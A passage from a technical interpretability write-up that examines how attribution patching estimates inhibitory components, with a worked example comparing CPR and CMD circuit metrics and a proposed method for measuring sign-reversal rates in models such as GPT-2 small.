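Suppose a model has five edges that add +2, +1.5, +1, −0.3 and −1.2 to the metric, so the full model scores 3 and the fully corrupted model scores 0. The table shows how each score responds when the method estimates four of the edges correctly but may get the strongest suppressor (−1.2) wrong. CPR and CMD are simple averages over circuits with one to five edges.

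| Estimate for the −1.2 edge | CPR (higher is better) | CMD (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| −1.2, correct | 1.15 | 0.17 |
| 0, missed | 1.09 | 0.28 |
| +1.2, reversed | 0.94 | 0.17 |

CMD is the same whether a suppressor's effect is estimated correctly or with the sign reversed, because both estimates have the same absolute value and the edge joins the circuit at the same point. CMD does change when the suppressor is missed, because the edge then joins last. CPR changes only slightly when the suppressor is missed, because signed selection puts it near the end anyway, but falls more when the estimate is reversed and the suppressor joins early. A low CPR could also come from overlooking a strong supporting edge, so the benchmark can't be used to count how many signs are wrong.

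The sufficiency test that Edin and colleagues use is also sensitive to sign, because it removes the lowest-scoring components first. If a method gives suppressors strongly negative scores, they are removed early, which raises the output and improves the method's sufficiency score. But the score can't separate this effect from the effects of removing components that do nothing.

### Measuring the missing rate

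To measure how often attribution patching misses, underestimates or reverses inhibition, researchers would need to keep the signed exact effect and the signed estimate for every component on every prompt, with the logit difference as the metric. They would also need to identify the inhibitory components without using the estimates, most simply by switching each component off and checking whether the metric rises. In IOI, the replacement activations should therefore come from prompts with unrelated names.

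The analysis also needs a minimum effect size $\theta$, because the sign of a tiny effect may depend on rounding. On IOI in GPT-2 small, where the average logit difference is 3.56, a threshold of 0.1 would exclude effects too small to matter for most purposes. With the cut-offs used above, the rate of reversal among inhibitory components is

$$F = \frac{\text{number with } |E|\ge\theta \text{ and } \hat{E}/E \le -0.1}{\text{number with } |E|\ge\theta}$$

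where both counts include only inhibitory components. The rates of missed and underestimated effects use the same denominator. Reporting the same three rates for supporting components would show whether inhibition is harder to estimate or whether attribution patching makes similar errors on both.

The results need to be separate for each model and node type, since the errors for a query before a softmax are very different from those for an MLP unit after its gate. They should also be separate for patches that switch inhibition off and patches that switch it on, because the errors for the two can differ as much as they did for the constructed SwiGLU gate.

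One circuit contains too few inhibitory components to estimate the reversal rate precisely. If the estimates for L10H7 and L11H10 both had the right sign, and these heads were a random sample of inhibitory heads, the 95% upper limit on the reversal rate would still be about 78%. Lowering the limit to 5% would take 59 independent inhibitory components with no reversals. Testing the same two heads on more prompts would show how consistent their estimates are, but wouldn't increase the number of independent components.

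Much of the measurement needed for head outputs has already been done. Zhang and Wang compared estimates with exact effects for 58,182 combinations of head and prompt in Pythia-410M, GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-2-2B, which together have 1,072 heads. If they kept the signed values, they could calculate how often the estimated and exact effects have opposite signs, without running the models again. Identifying the inhibitory heads would take extra runs, because a random replacement token doesn't reliably switch a head off. New exact measurements would also be needed for queries, keys and closed gates, the nodes where saturation can hide the largest effects.
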